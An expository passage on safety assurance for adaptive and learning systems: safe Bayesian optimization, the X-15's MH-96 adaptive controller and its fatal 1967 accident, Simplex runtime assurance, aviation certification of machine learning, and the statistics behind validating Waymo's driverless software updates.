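The third assumption is difficult to meet even in a constant environment. According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), nobody has a practical way to obtain the limit on the norm for a real, unknown function. The paper proposes an algorithm that bases safety only on a known rate of change and noise limit. For example, if a measurement is 1.8 and the error is at most 0.3, the true performance is at least 1.5, and the rest of the calculation proceeds as before. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests taking the rate of change from physical knowledge or a detailed simulator. This rate is easier to check than a norm, but taking it from a simulator brings back the reality gap.

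A changing function is the most serious problem, because SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set. It would keep treating a setting as safe even after a worn propeller had made it unsafe. One remedy is to give old measurements less weight. Suppose performance in the earlier example can fall by at most 0.1 an hour. After t hours, the lower bound is 1.5 − 0.1t for the known setting and 0.5 − 0.1t for the setting 1 unit away. Without new measurements, the rule forbids the more distant setting after 5 hours and the known one after 15. The quadrotor therefore has to keep testing to retain its existing settings, and someone has to know how fast performance can fall. The assumed limit would not hold if a rotor suddenly broke.

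Researchers have developed several variants along these lines. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) combines SafeOpt with methods for deciding which old data to discard. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) builds time into the model, so that older measurements count for less when it predicts performance. Contextual methods add a measured condition, such as wind speed, to the model's inputs, so they help only with changes that the robot can measure.

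*Recovery RL*, a 2020 paper, describes a different approach for robots that learn by reinforcement, meaning by trying actions and receiving rewards. The system learns from stored data which situations are likely to lead to a safety violation, and a separate recovery policy takes over in those situations. This resembles runtime assurance, except that the controller that takes over is learned instead of verified.

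### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

The hexapod doesn't search for gaits outside its map, and SafeOpt can't explore past a band of bad settings, so both may miss better options. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that refusing to accept any such limit has severe consequences.

Their theorem concerns an agent that is certain to become optimal eventually in every computable environment, meaning any world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. In every such world, the difference between the best achievable value V* and the agent's value V must shrink to zero with probability 1. Value is expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best achievable value is measured from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a pit satisfies the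 definition if it does as well as possible from there. Such agents exist in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes one that explores more when it expects to learn more.

The theorem also assumes that the real world does not offer the agent near-maximal reward forever. Under these assumptions, the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or reach a point after which none of its actions has a recognisable chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent such as an autopilot would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer cause a crash.

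In the proof, an agent has pulled a lever n times and gained nothing. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after the next pull. To be optimal in that world, the agent has to pull the lever again. The same argument applies after every later pull, so the agent pulls the lever infinitely often. It also applies to every other course of action the agent keeps having the chance to try. If one of these destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, this is about 0.004% after 1,000 attempts.

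Prior knowledge helps because it lets the agent dismiss the deceptive world, or at least consider it too unlikely to be worth testing. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the second action will always give 0. If it tries this action at step 100 and gets 0, that probability rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent stops exploring and never finds out if the second action starts giving 1 at step 200.

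SafeOpt uses prior knowledge in a similar way. Its limit on the rate of change rules out the possibility that a setting just beside a good one is disastrous, and it does not claim to find the best setting overall. The prior knowledge has to be correct, because an agent that is wrongly confident that a lever is harmless can be destroyed the first time it pulls it. An agent that escapes the theorem is no longer certain to be ruined, but ruin is still possible.

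It is unclear how much the theorem matters for ordinary machines. It does not specify how long destruction takes, and a robot may wear out first. The second outcome is also not always bad. A small robot in a padded arena cannot destroy itself, and it loses nothing useful as a result. Cohen and colleagues are more concerned with advanced agents in the open world. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can get from any state back to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. Methods justified by that assumption could fail badly where it is false.

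Their own alternative is an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot. The agent hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. Instead of a safe map or a known rate of change, this approach requires a mentor who does not take ruinous risks.

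### Adapting on board or learning from a fleet

Robots in commercial use in 2025 and 2026 seem to adapt mostly in more limited ways than the damaged hexapod. Kim's 2026 experiments on recovery from lost legs are still confined to simulation. For milder changes, such as new terrain or a heavier load, Kim points to rapid motor adaptation. One network estimates conditions such as the slipperiness of the ground from the robot's recent movements, and passes the estimate to a second network that controls walking. Developers train both networks in simulation and keep their weights frozen during use. The robot's behaviour changes within a fraction of a second, but the controller stays the same. Developers can therefore test the finished version before release, though they still have to cover the range of conditions that the first network might estimate.

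Larger changes can come from offline evolution on recordings from a whole fleet, which is especially useful for rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 days of operation, a single robot has it about once in three years, while a fleet of 1,000 robots records about 30 cases a month. But a robot that loses a leg today must wait for next month's release unless it already carries something like the hexapod's map.

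## Aircraft that adjust their own control laws

An aircraft's response to its controls changes during a flight. A small movement of the tail turns the aircraft sharply in dense air at high speed but has almost no effect in thin air. The control law, the formula that turns pilot commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces, has to allow for this. For example, a law might move the tail by K degrees for every degree per second of unwanted rotation. The multiplier K, called a gain, should be low in dense air and high in thin air. Engineers can fix K at a compromise value or use gain scheduling, which takes K from a prepared table of values for different speeds and altitudes. An adaptive flight control system instead adjusts K in flight according to how the aircraft responds. This is online evolution of a very small part of the system, sometimes only one number for each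 axis of rotation.

### How the X-15 found its gains

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. Its fastest flight reached Mach 6.7, and its highest reached 354,200 feet (108 km). In a flight of about 12 minutes, it could go from dense air almost to a vacuum and back. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the control gains. The third carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell.

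According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 converted the position of the pilot's stick into a desired rate of rotation, compared this with the measured rate, and moved the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The gain determines how far the surfaces move for a given difference. A higher gain makes an aircraft follow commands more closely, but above a certain value, which NASA calls the critical gain, the controller overcorrects and the aircraft begins to oscillate. The MH-96 therefore raised each gain until a faint oscillation appeared, then adjusted it to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

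Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove these adjustments as

y = |filtered controller output| − k,

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability would appear, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. If k is 0.2 and the filtered output is 0.3, then y is 0.1 and the gain falls. If the filtered output is 0.05, then y is −0.15 and the gain rises. (These values are only illustrations.)

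The method worked well for most of the program. Over 65 flights, the MH-96 handled re-entry better than the fixed-gain system because its high gains damped oscillations before the air grew dense. Pilots rated the two systems about equally in most other phases of flight. The MH-96 also did not depend on accurate aerodynamic data. Engineers once coated one half of the horizontal tail with experimental heat-resistant material, making it an inch thicker than the other half, and the aircraft's handling did not change.

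The oscillation signal could cause the gain changer to set the gain too high or too low. Electrical noise or vigorous stick movements could register as an oscillation and drive the gain too low. On one flight, noise degraded control so much that the pilot switched to manual control of the reaction controls, the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for its tail to work.

A large command could push the electronics to their limits, hiding the small oscillations that the gain changer was supposed to detect. The gain then rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the actuators were moving as fast as they could, after which it sustained itself. Because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, saturation in one axis could leave no control in the other. NASA reports two flights on which the pilot briefly lost roll control in this way.

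### The last flight of the third X-15

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the third X-15 on its 65th flight, which was to reach about 250,000 feet and carry several experiments. One was a moving probe in a pod on the right wingtip, which nobody had operated at high altitude before. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*.

| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event |
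|---|---|
| 1:00 | The probe's motor begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
| 1:21 | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 1:33 | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, exceeds the intended angles, and the nose starts drifting to the right |
| 2:21 | He reports that the pitch and roll dampers have disengaged |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the small rockets |
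| 3:46 | The electrical disturbance ends |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a violent oscillation |
| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up |

Adams was killed in the accident on X-15 Flight 3-65. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

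The electrical fault started the sequence by disturbing the instruments and the control system at the same time. According to Barshi and colleagues, management had not required environmental tests for experimental equipment that it did not consider critical to flight. Ground controllers saw erratic data and heard Adams report the warning lights, but kept telling him the flight looked good. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted the mission when they saw clear signs of trouble.

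The pilot's role is more disputed. The accident board suspected that Adams was prone to disorientation. It recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. A NASA history (2015) says more cautiously that the electrical trouble "may have disoriented him". Barshi and colleagues find no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. They point instead to his main attitude instrument, which had two modes. Adams had switched it to the less familiar mode, but his later control movements matched the normal one. If they are right, he probably misread the display, and screening pilots for vertigo would not have prevented that.

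The adaptive controller, the MH-96, contributed in two ways. Earlier in the flight, its design let the electrical fault interfere with Adams's control of the aircraft. The MH-96 switched on the reaction control rockets based on its gains, so noise that lowered the gains would also have tended to switch the rockets off. This is a likely reason for the intermittent rocket control that Barshi and colleagues describe.

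After the spin, the MH-96 controller drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Barshi and colleagues attribute the break-up to the resulting loads. Adams should have disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and they believe he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation, though nobody can know whether he could then have pulled out of the dive.

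Before the accident, engineers knew that the MH-96, the X-15's adaptive flight control system, tended to oscillate near maximum gain. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) treats the loss as an interaction between electrical, control and display failures that also affected the pilot's decisions. The MH-96 had a check on its own changes, but it measured only the size of an oscillation, which saturation could hide.

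### A better controller, in simulation

Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller could have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 and the MH-96, then reduced the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80% after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. When they replaced the MH-96 with a new adaptive controller, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the manoeuvre.

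Dydek and colleagues conclude that with today's controllers, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe, which goes well beyond what their simulation supports. They had no recorded flight data from the accident, and they write in their own list of events that the electrical disturbance degraded control "slightly", which is hard to reconcile with an 80% loss on one side. Their simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin. The new controller would not have fixed the arcing probe or the confusing display. The study does show that a better adaptive controller can handle one severe fault that a model of the old one could not.

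### What a stability proof assumes

The new controller came with a proof of stability, which the MH-96 lacked. A much simpler controller shows how such proofs work. Let x be the error in the aircraft's rate of rotation, and suppose that it changes according to

dx/dt = ax + u,

where a is an unknown constant and u is the control action. If a is positive, the error grows when nobody corrects it. The controller applies u = −kx and adjusts its own gain by the rule dk/dt = γx², where γ is a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation. The gain therefore rises for as long as there is an error.

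An engineer who knew a could choose the gain k* = a + 1, and the error would then decay steadily. The proof combines the error with the distance between k and k* in a single quantity:

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x².

V can never increase, so the error and the gain both stay bounded, and the error therefore shrinks to zero. The controller does not require the value of a. A quantity used this way is called a Lyapunov function. The proof covers every value the gain will take, so it provides the kind of guarantee about the update rule that a self-changing system needs.

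But it relies on several assumptions:

- The aircraft's dynamics have the stated form, and a stays constant.
- The controls push in the expected direction with a known strength.
- The actuators respond instantly and can push as hard as the controller commands.
- The sensors have no noise.

Noise alone can make this controller unstable. Because x² is never negative, the gain can never fall. If noise keeps the average of x² at 0.01 and γ is 1, the gain rises by 0.01 every second. If the actuator also responds a tenth of a second late, then in the simplest case, where a is zero, the system becomes unstable once the gain exceeds π/(2 × 0.1), or about 15.7. Starting from zero, the gain reaches that level in about 26 minutes, even if the aircraft has no fault.

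Engineers' remedies include ignoring small errors, pulling the gain slowly back towards a nominal value, and setting a hard upper limit. Each remedy changes the controller, so it requires a revised proof, which usually establishes that the error will stay small rather than vanish.

Dydek and colleagues relax the assumption that actuators are unlimited. Their controller uses the known actuator limits to calculate how much of the error comes from reaching them, and adapts only to the rest. This addresses the kind of saturation that made the MH-96 adapt incorrectly. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) describes a version that also uses gain scheduling. *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* (Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) proves that an aircraft's motion stays bounded if the commands it follows vary slowly enough,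 a condition that an emergency manoeuvre may not meet.

A lack of control power limits what can be guaranteed. In the simple example, suppose a = 1 and the control action is limited to values between −1 and 1. From x = 0.5, full opposite control reduces the error. From x = 2, the error grows at a rate of at least 1 whatever the controller does. Any guarantee for such a system must therefore specify the starting states it covers.

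### A neural network on an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested an adaptive neural network on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller translated the pilot's commands into desired angular accelerations and used a stored model of the undamaged aircraft to calculate how the control surfaces should move. The network added corrections to the desired accelerations. Its weights changed in flight according to the difference between desired and actual motion.

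The engineers simulated failures in software so that the pilot could cancel them at once. In one test, the software held one stabilator, a movable half of the horizontal tail, at a fixed angle. In another, it made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards, small surfaces near the nose, responded to the aircraft's motion.

In 2007, NASA engineers Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported mixed results from the stabilator tests. Test pilots flew in formation with and without adaptation. A frozen stabilator mixes pitch and roll, and the network was supposed to separate them again. It generally improved the pitch response, but in roll the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections reinforce a swing instead of damping it. A proof that treats the pilot's commands as an outside input may not cover this problem, because the pilot was adapting as well.

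The project relied on safeguards outside the network. A limiter restricted the network's corrections before they reached the control surfaces, and both the pilot and automatic checks could return the aircraft to the conventional controller. The tests stayed within a limited range of speeds and altitudes. These precautions worked regardless of the network's weights, so the engineers could test the network in flight without predicting everything it might learn.

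NASA later tested a more modest design on an F/A-18, with scenarios based on the agency's Space Launch System rocket. Adaptation changed only one multiplier on the output of a conventional controller. The multiplier stayed near 1 in normal flight, rose when the aircraft strayed too far from the desired motion, and fell when rapid oscillations appeared. On some flights, engineers deliberately made the control system excite a vibration of the airframe, which the adaptive element then suppressed. Like the MH-96, this design uses oscillation as a warning, but it starts from a controller that works well without adaptation.

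### Where software assurance assumes a fixed program

An adaptive control system that has flown successfully in research is still far from being certified for passenger service. According to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (2015), a study for NASA by the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the research firm SIFT, the central difficulty is that civil certification assumes developers can completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes similar difficulties even for learned components that never change in flight.

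In the first step, engineers trace each requirement, such as a return to level flight within five seconds of a gust, to the lines of code that implement it. They can trace an adaptive controller's update rule, dk/dt = γx², in this way, but the gain k in use at any moment depends on the gusts, noise and commands since take-off. The requirement therefore has to hold for every gain the rule could produce.

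Developers then run tests against the requirements and measure how much of the program's structure the tests exercise. This helps in conventional software because an untested branch may contain an unintended function. But one test at k = 2 executes the whole line u = −kx, even though the aircraft may be unstable at k = 16. The measure is nearly meaningless for neural networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every neuron contributes to some degree to every calculation.

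In the third step, configuration control, the developer records which version passed the tests and installs that version on every aircraft. If the software changes later, the developer must analyse which evidence still applies. Two aircraft with the same adaptive software may behave differently after flying for an hour in different weather, so the version number no longer identifies the tested behaviour.

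An ordinary autopilot may store a running total of past errors, and nobody treats each new total as a new program. The same reasoning applies well to a controller with a few gains that stay within proven limits and reset after each flight, because engineers can verify the update rule over the whole permitted range. It is much weaker for a network with thousands of changing weights, because nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the combinations. Successful flights provide little evidence about rare faults, since the third X-15 had landed safely 64 times before it crashed.

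### Simplex and runtime assurance

Runtime assurance avoids having to verify the changing controller. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could replace control software while a system was running. Simplex pairs a complex controller, which can change, with a verified baseline controller. Switching logic hands control to the baseline before the system leaves the set of recoverable states, from which the baseline can still keep it safe. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend on the quality of the complex controller's decisions.

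The timing of the switch is critical. If a vehicle is travelling towards a wall at 10 metres per second and its baseline controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is v²/(2b) = 100/10 = 10 metres. A state is recoverable if the vehicle is at least its current stopping distance from the wall.

A monitor that waits until the wall is exactly 10 metres away may act too late, because it checks the state only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds and the complex controller can accelerate the vehicle at up to 2 metres per second squared. Before the next check, the vehicle could travel 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second. It would then need 10.2²/10 = 10.40 metres to stop. The monitor should leave the complex controller in control only if the wall is at least 1.01 + 10.40 = 11.41 metres away. If the distance sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the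 threshold rises to 11.91 metres.

The guarantee again follows by induction. If the complex controller keeps control after one check, the vehicle will still be in a recoverable state at the next. This holds even if the complex controller has changed its parameters in the meantime and now behaves badly. The safety evidence therefore remains valid after an update to the complex controller, provided the update can't alter the monitor, the baseline or the vehicle's maximum acceleration.

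A change in the world can still invalidate the evidence. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 2.5 metres per second squared, but the monitor's calculation still uses 5. If the baseline takes over 11.41 metres from the wall, at 10 metres per second, the vehicle hits the wall at √(100 − 2 × 2.5 × 11.41), or about 6.6 metres per second, even though every part has worked as specified. The engineers could assume weaker brakes, but the monitor would then interrupt the complex controller more often in dry weather, reducing the benefit of adapting.

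A related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, is already in service on F-16 fighters. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map, and takes over at the last moment to roll the wings level and pull up. The US Air Force credits it with saving pilots who had lost consciousness or awareness of their situation. It uses the same logic, with the human pilot as the unverified controller.

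Cofer and colleagues demonstrated the approach with a learned component in 2020. A neural network estimated an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images so that the aircraft could taxi along it, while separate monitors watched for unsafe behaviour. The system kept the aircraft safe even when the network had defects. Safety is easier to maintain during taxiing than in flight because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

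In the air, the baseline has to keep the aircraft flying, and the monitor has to detect the danger while recovery is still possible. The F-16's system cannot detect a mast that is missing from its terrain map. In the X-15, the electrical fault disturbed instruments that a monitor might have depended on. A monitor with independent sensors might have disengaged the MH-96 once its oscillation began, but by then the aircraft was in an inverted dive, and it started to break up 17 seconds later. To save the aircraft reliably, the monitor would have had to act before the spin.

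### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States currently focus their approval of machine learning on models that stay fixed in operation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only components developed by offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. This excludes learning in operation, though EASA has not ruled it out permanently.

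EASA also initially excludes machine learning, even frozen models, from software and hardware at the two highest design assurance levels, A and B. The scale runs from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

These positions come from guidance that is not yet binding regulation. EASA describes its 2024 concept paper as a first set of objectives that companies can use until formal rules are available. Its rulemaking task on AI is meant to produce those rules, and the agency opened a first proposal for consultation in November 2025.

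The FAA has worked through individual projects rather than writing general guidance first. Its initial approvals will also focus on models that are not updated after deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, in which a small neural network recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets existing requirements, and the network received no exemption for being only one part of a larger system. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, neither authority's approach lets developers get planned changes approved in advance, as some medical regulators do.

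The two authorities are also helping to write a joint standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, through the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, the first edition was due in mid-2026. EASA worried that it would arrive too late for its rulemaking, while the FAA thought it focused too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The planned first edition covers only levels C and D, because the working group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. An airliner's primary flight controller would normally be at level A, so even a frozen neural network could not fill that role under the first edition.

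## Driverless cars and evidence that a software update can make obsolete

A driverless taxi fleet improves by offline evolution, so its software stays fixed between releases. The operator of a large fleet can measure safety from millions of miles of ordinary use, which the makers of an experimental aircraft cannot do. But after every update, it is unclear how much of that record still applies.

Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes the most detailed record of any operator.

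### From a recorded junction to a new release

Waymo's public safety report gives the example of a junction in Mesa, Arizona, where cars may turn left on a flashing yellow arrow if they give way to oncoming traffic. Engineers rebuilt the junction in simulation from the cars' sensor recordings and had the software practise the turn thousands of times. They also varied the scene, for example by changing the speed of the oncoming cars, to check that the skill did not depend on one recording.

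Recordings also have a reality gap. If another car was following the taxi closely and the candidate software brakes a second earlier than the old software did, the recorded car carries on as before and drives through the simulated taxi. The simulator therefore has to predict how the following car would have reacted, and the test's reliability depends on the accuracy of that prediction.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. Waymo reports that the software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second result is more informative, since a car that never speeds or runs a red light will start few conflicts.

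Before releasing an update, Waymo reviews each release candidate against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the running of the service. It supports its decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to drive without a human. According to the safety report, new software goes first to a few cars on the road and later to the whole fleet.

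A small first stage of a rollout mainly catches frequent faults. If 5% of the fleet ran a candidate update for a week, those cars would drive roughly 200,000 miles. They would average 0.13 injury crashes at Waymo's usual rate and 0.27 at double that rate, so the most likely number in either case is zero.

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo taxi in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup pointed in a different direction from the tow truck. Waymo installed corrected software across the fleet between 20 December and 12 January. The recall it filed in February 2024, covering 444 vehicles, was a legal record of that completed repair.

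### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a version fails at a rate of p per mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the operator needs a record so long that a version failing at rate p would have had at most a 5% chance of producing it. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so

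n ≈ 3/p.

The 3,000 trials for the delivery robot's brakes come from the same formula, with p = 0.1%.

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives an n of about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

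Waymo's fleet now covers that distance much faster. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's total as more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June. That is about 51 million miles in a quarter, or 17 million a month. The table applies the formula to Waymo's estimates of human crash rates in the areas where it operates, and to Kalra and Paddock's figure for deaths.

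| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time at the fleet's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 25 days |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

The failure-free test is too strict for crashes that cause ordinary injuries or deploy airbags, because Waymo's cars do have such crashes and the test should measure how many. The figure for deaths is also only a rough comparison, because it covers all American roads and counts people killed, while the other rates count vehicles in crashes on city streets.

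Suppose that Waymo releases new software every month and may not count miles driven by earlier versions, so no version ever has more than a month's evidence. By its last week, a version might have just enough miles to show that it causes fewer serious injuries than human drivers do. It could show very little about deaths. A month without a death would support only the claim that the death rate is below 3 in 17 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate. A version five times as deadly as human drivers would still have a 40% chance of getting through the month without a death.

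By June 2026 the fleet's total had almost reached Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but those miles were spread across many versions of the software. They were not free of deaths either. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the other vehicles. This counts as a failure if the claim covers every crash the software is involved in, but not if it covers only crashes the software causes.

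### Failure rates too low to test

Designers of airliner systems aim for an even lower failure rate, no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p formula, a single copy of the software would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to demonstrate that rate. With human drivers, there are about 3 deaths per 10 million hours of driving, assuming cars average 25 miles an hour. That rate is hundreds of times higher than the aviation target, which is why a large fleet of cars can get near the number of hours needed to test for it.

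Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that this problem is unavoidable for life-critical software. Redundancy does not solve it, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Suppose two teams write separate programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both programs will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of one program's failures coincide with a failure of the other, the joint rate is once in 10 million hours, a thousand times worse. To show that fewer failures coincide, the developers would need about as much testing as redundancy was meant to save.

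In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If an assessor starts with almost no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

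t/(t + s).

When s equals t, this probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure gives only an even chance of another thousand. To claim much more, an assessor needs a strong belief based on other evidence, such as a proof or experience with similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such sources could justify the extreme figures.

Testing works well for more modest claims. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support that claim. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, includes the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely low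 failure rates.

The calculations so far have assumed that miles are independent, which is optimistic, as the towed pickup shows. Every car in a fleet carries the same fault, so the fleet may drive for months without meeting the situation that triggers it and then fail twice in a few minutes. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor can include doubt about independence in the calculation. Salako and Zhao warn that when failures cluster, a program with an unacceptably high failure rate can be very likely to pass a long test.

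### When old miles still count

Restarting the count at zero is often too harsh. If engineers correct how the software predicts the movement of towed vehicles and change nothing else, it would be strange to discard all the evidence of how the fleet handles red lights. Evidence from the old version carries over if there are good grounds to think the new version is no worse.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out what an assessor can claim about a new system, given evidence about the old one and some confidence that the new one is an improvement. Their conservative method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with both. Even an assessor who is certain that the new system is better will get an overly optimistic answer by taking the old system's probabilities as a starting point and then adding the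 new system's test results.

Suppose a system is acceptable if it fails less than once in 10 million miles. The old version is equally likely to be good, failing once in 100 million miles, or bad, failing once in a million. The new version then drives 3 million miles without a failure. A good version does this with probability e^(−0.03), or 97%, and a bad one with probability e^(−3), or 5%. If the assessor applies the old version's 50/50 odds to the new one, the chance that the new version is good is 0.97/(0.97 + 0.05), or about 95%.

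But suppose the engineers only half repaired the bad version, so that it now fails once in 5 million miles. The new software is at least as good as the old in every case, but the partial repair makes the remaining fault harder to find, and the half-repaired version would pass the test 55% of the time. The chance that the new version is good is therefore only 0.97/(0.97 + 0.55), or 64%.

The conclusion also depends heavily on how confident the assessor was to begin with. Suppose a good version would cause almost no deaths, a bad one would be exactly as deadly as human drivers, and the assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that the update is bad. A month of 17 million miles without a death lowers that chance only to 4.2%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 150 million such miles, or nine months. An assessor who starts at 20% needs about 290 million miles, and one who starts at 1% needs none. For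 rare harms, then, assessors need to have most of their confidence in a new version before it reaches the road.

The operator's record with earlier updates might provide that confidence, but the same formula applies. Sixty releases in a row without a bad one would show only that fewer than about 3/60, or 5%, of releases are bad. Somebody would also have to recognise a bad release, and recognising one that causes more deaths runs into the original problem of measuring rare events.

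The same reasoning applies when driverless cars move to a new city. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, by Salako, Strigini and Zhao, covers claims such as "proven in use", where success with one system or in one environment supports a claim about another. An operator that takes software proven in Phoenix to a snowy city relies on such a claim, even if it has not changed the code.

### What the fleet's record pools together

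Waymo reports that, through the end of June 2026, its cars had been in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. They had also been in 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

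Waymo did this analysis itself, but with methods from peer-reviewed papers and data that anyone can download. The analysis adjusts the human rates for the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, but not for the time of day. It excludes motorways and includes almost no driving in snow. The human rates cover all drivers, including drunk ones, so the analysis does not show how the software compares with a careful, sober driver. None of these limitations seems likely to account for a difference as large as 82%. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone.

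Waymo pools the figures for all the software and hardware versions that have driven without a human, because dividing the miles among versions would leave too few in each group. That reason is sound, but pooling can hide a decline in safety. The second quarter of 2026 supplied about 19% of all the miles. If that quarter's software had caused injury crashes at twice the earlier rate, the pooled rate would have risen from 0.67 to 0.80 per million miles, and the reported reduction in injury crashes would have changed from 82% to 79%. A series of updates that each made the driving slightly worse would be even harder to notice.

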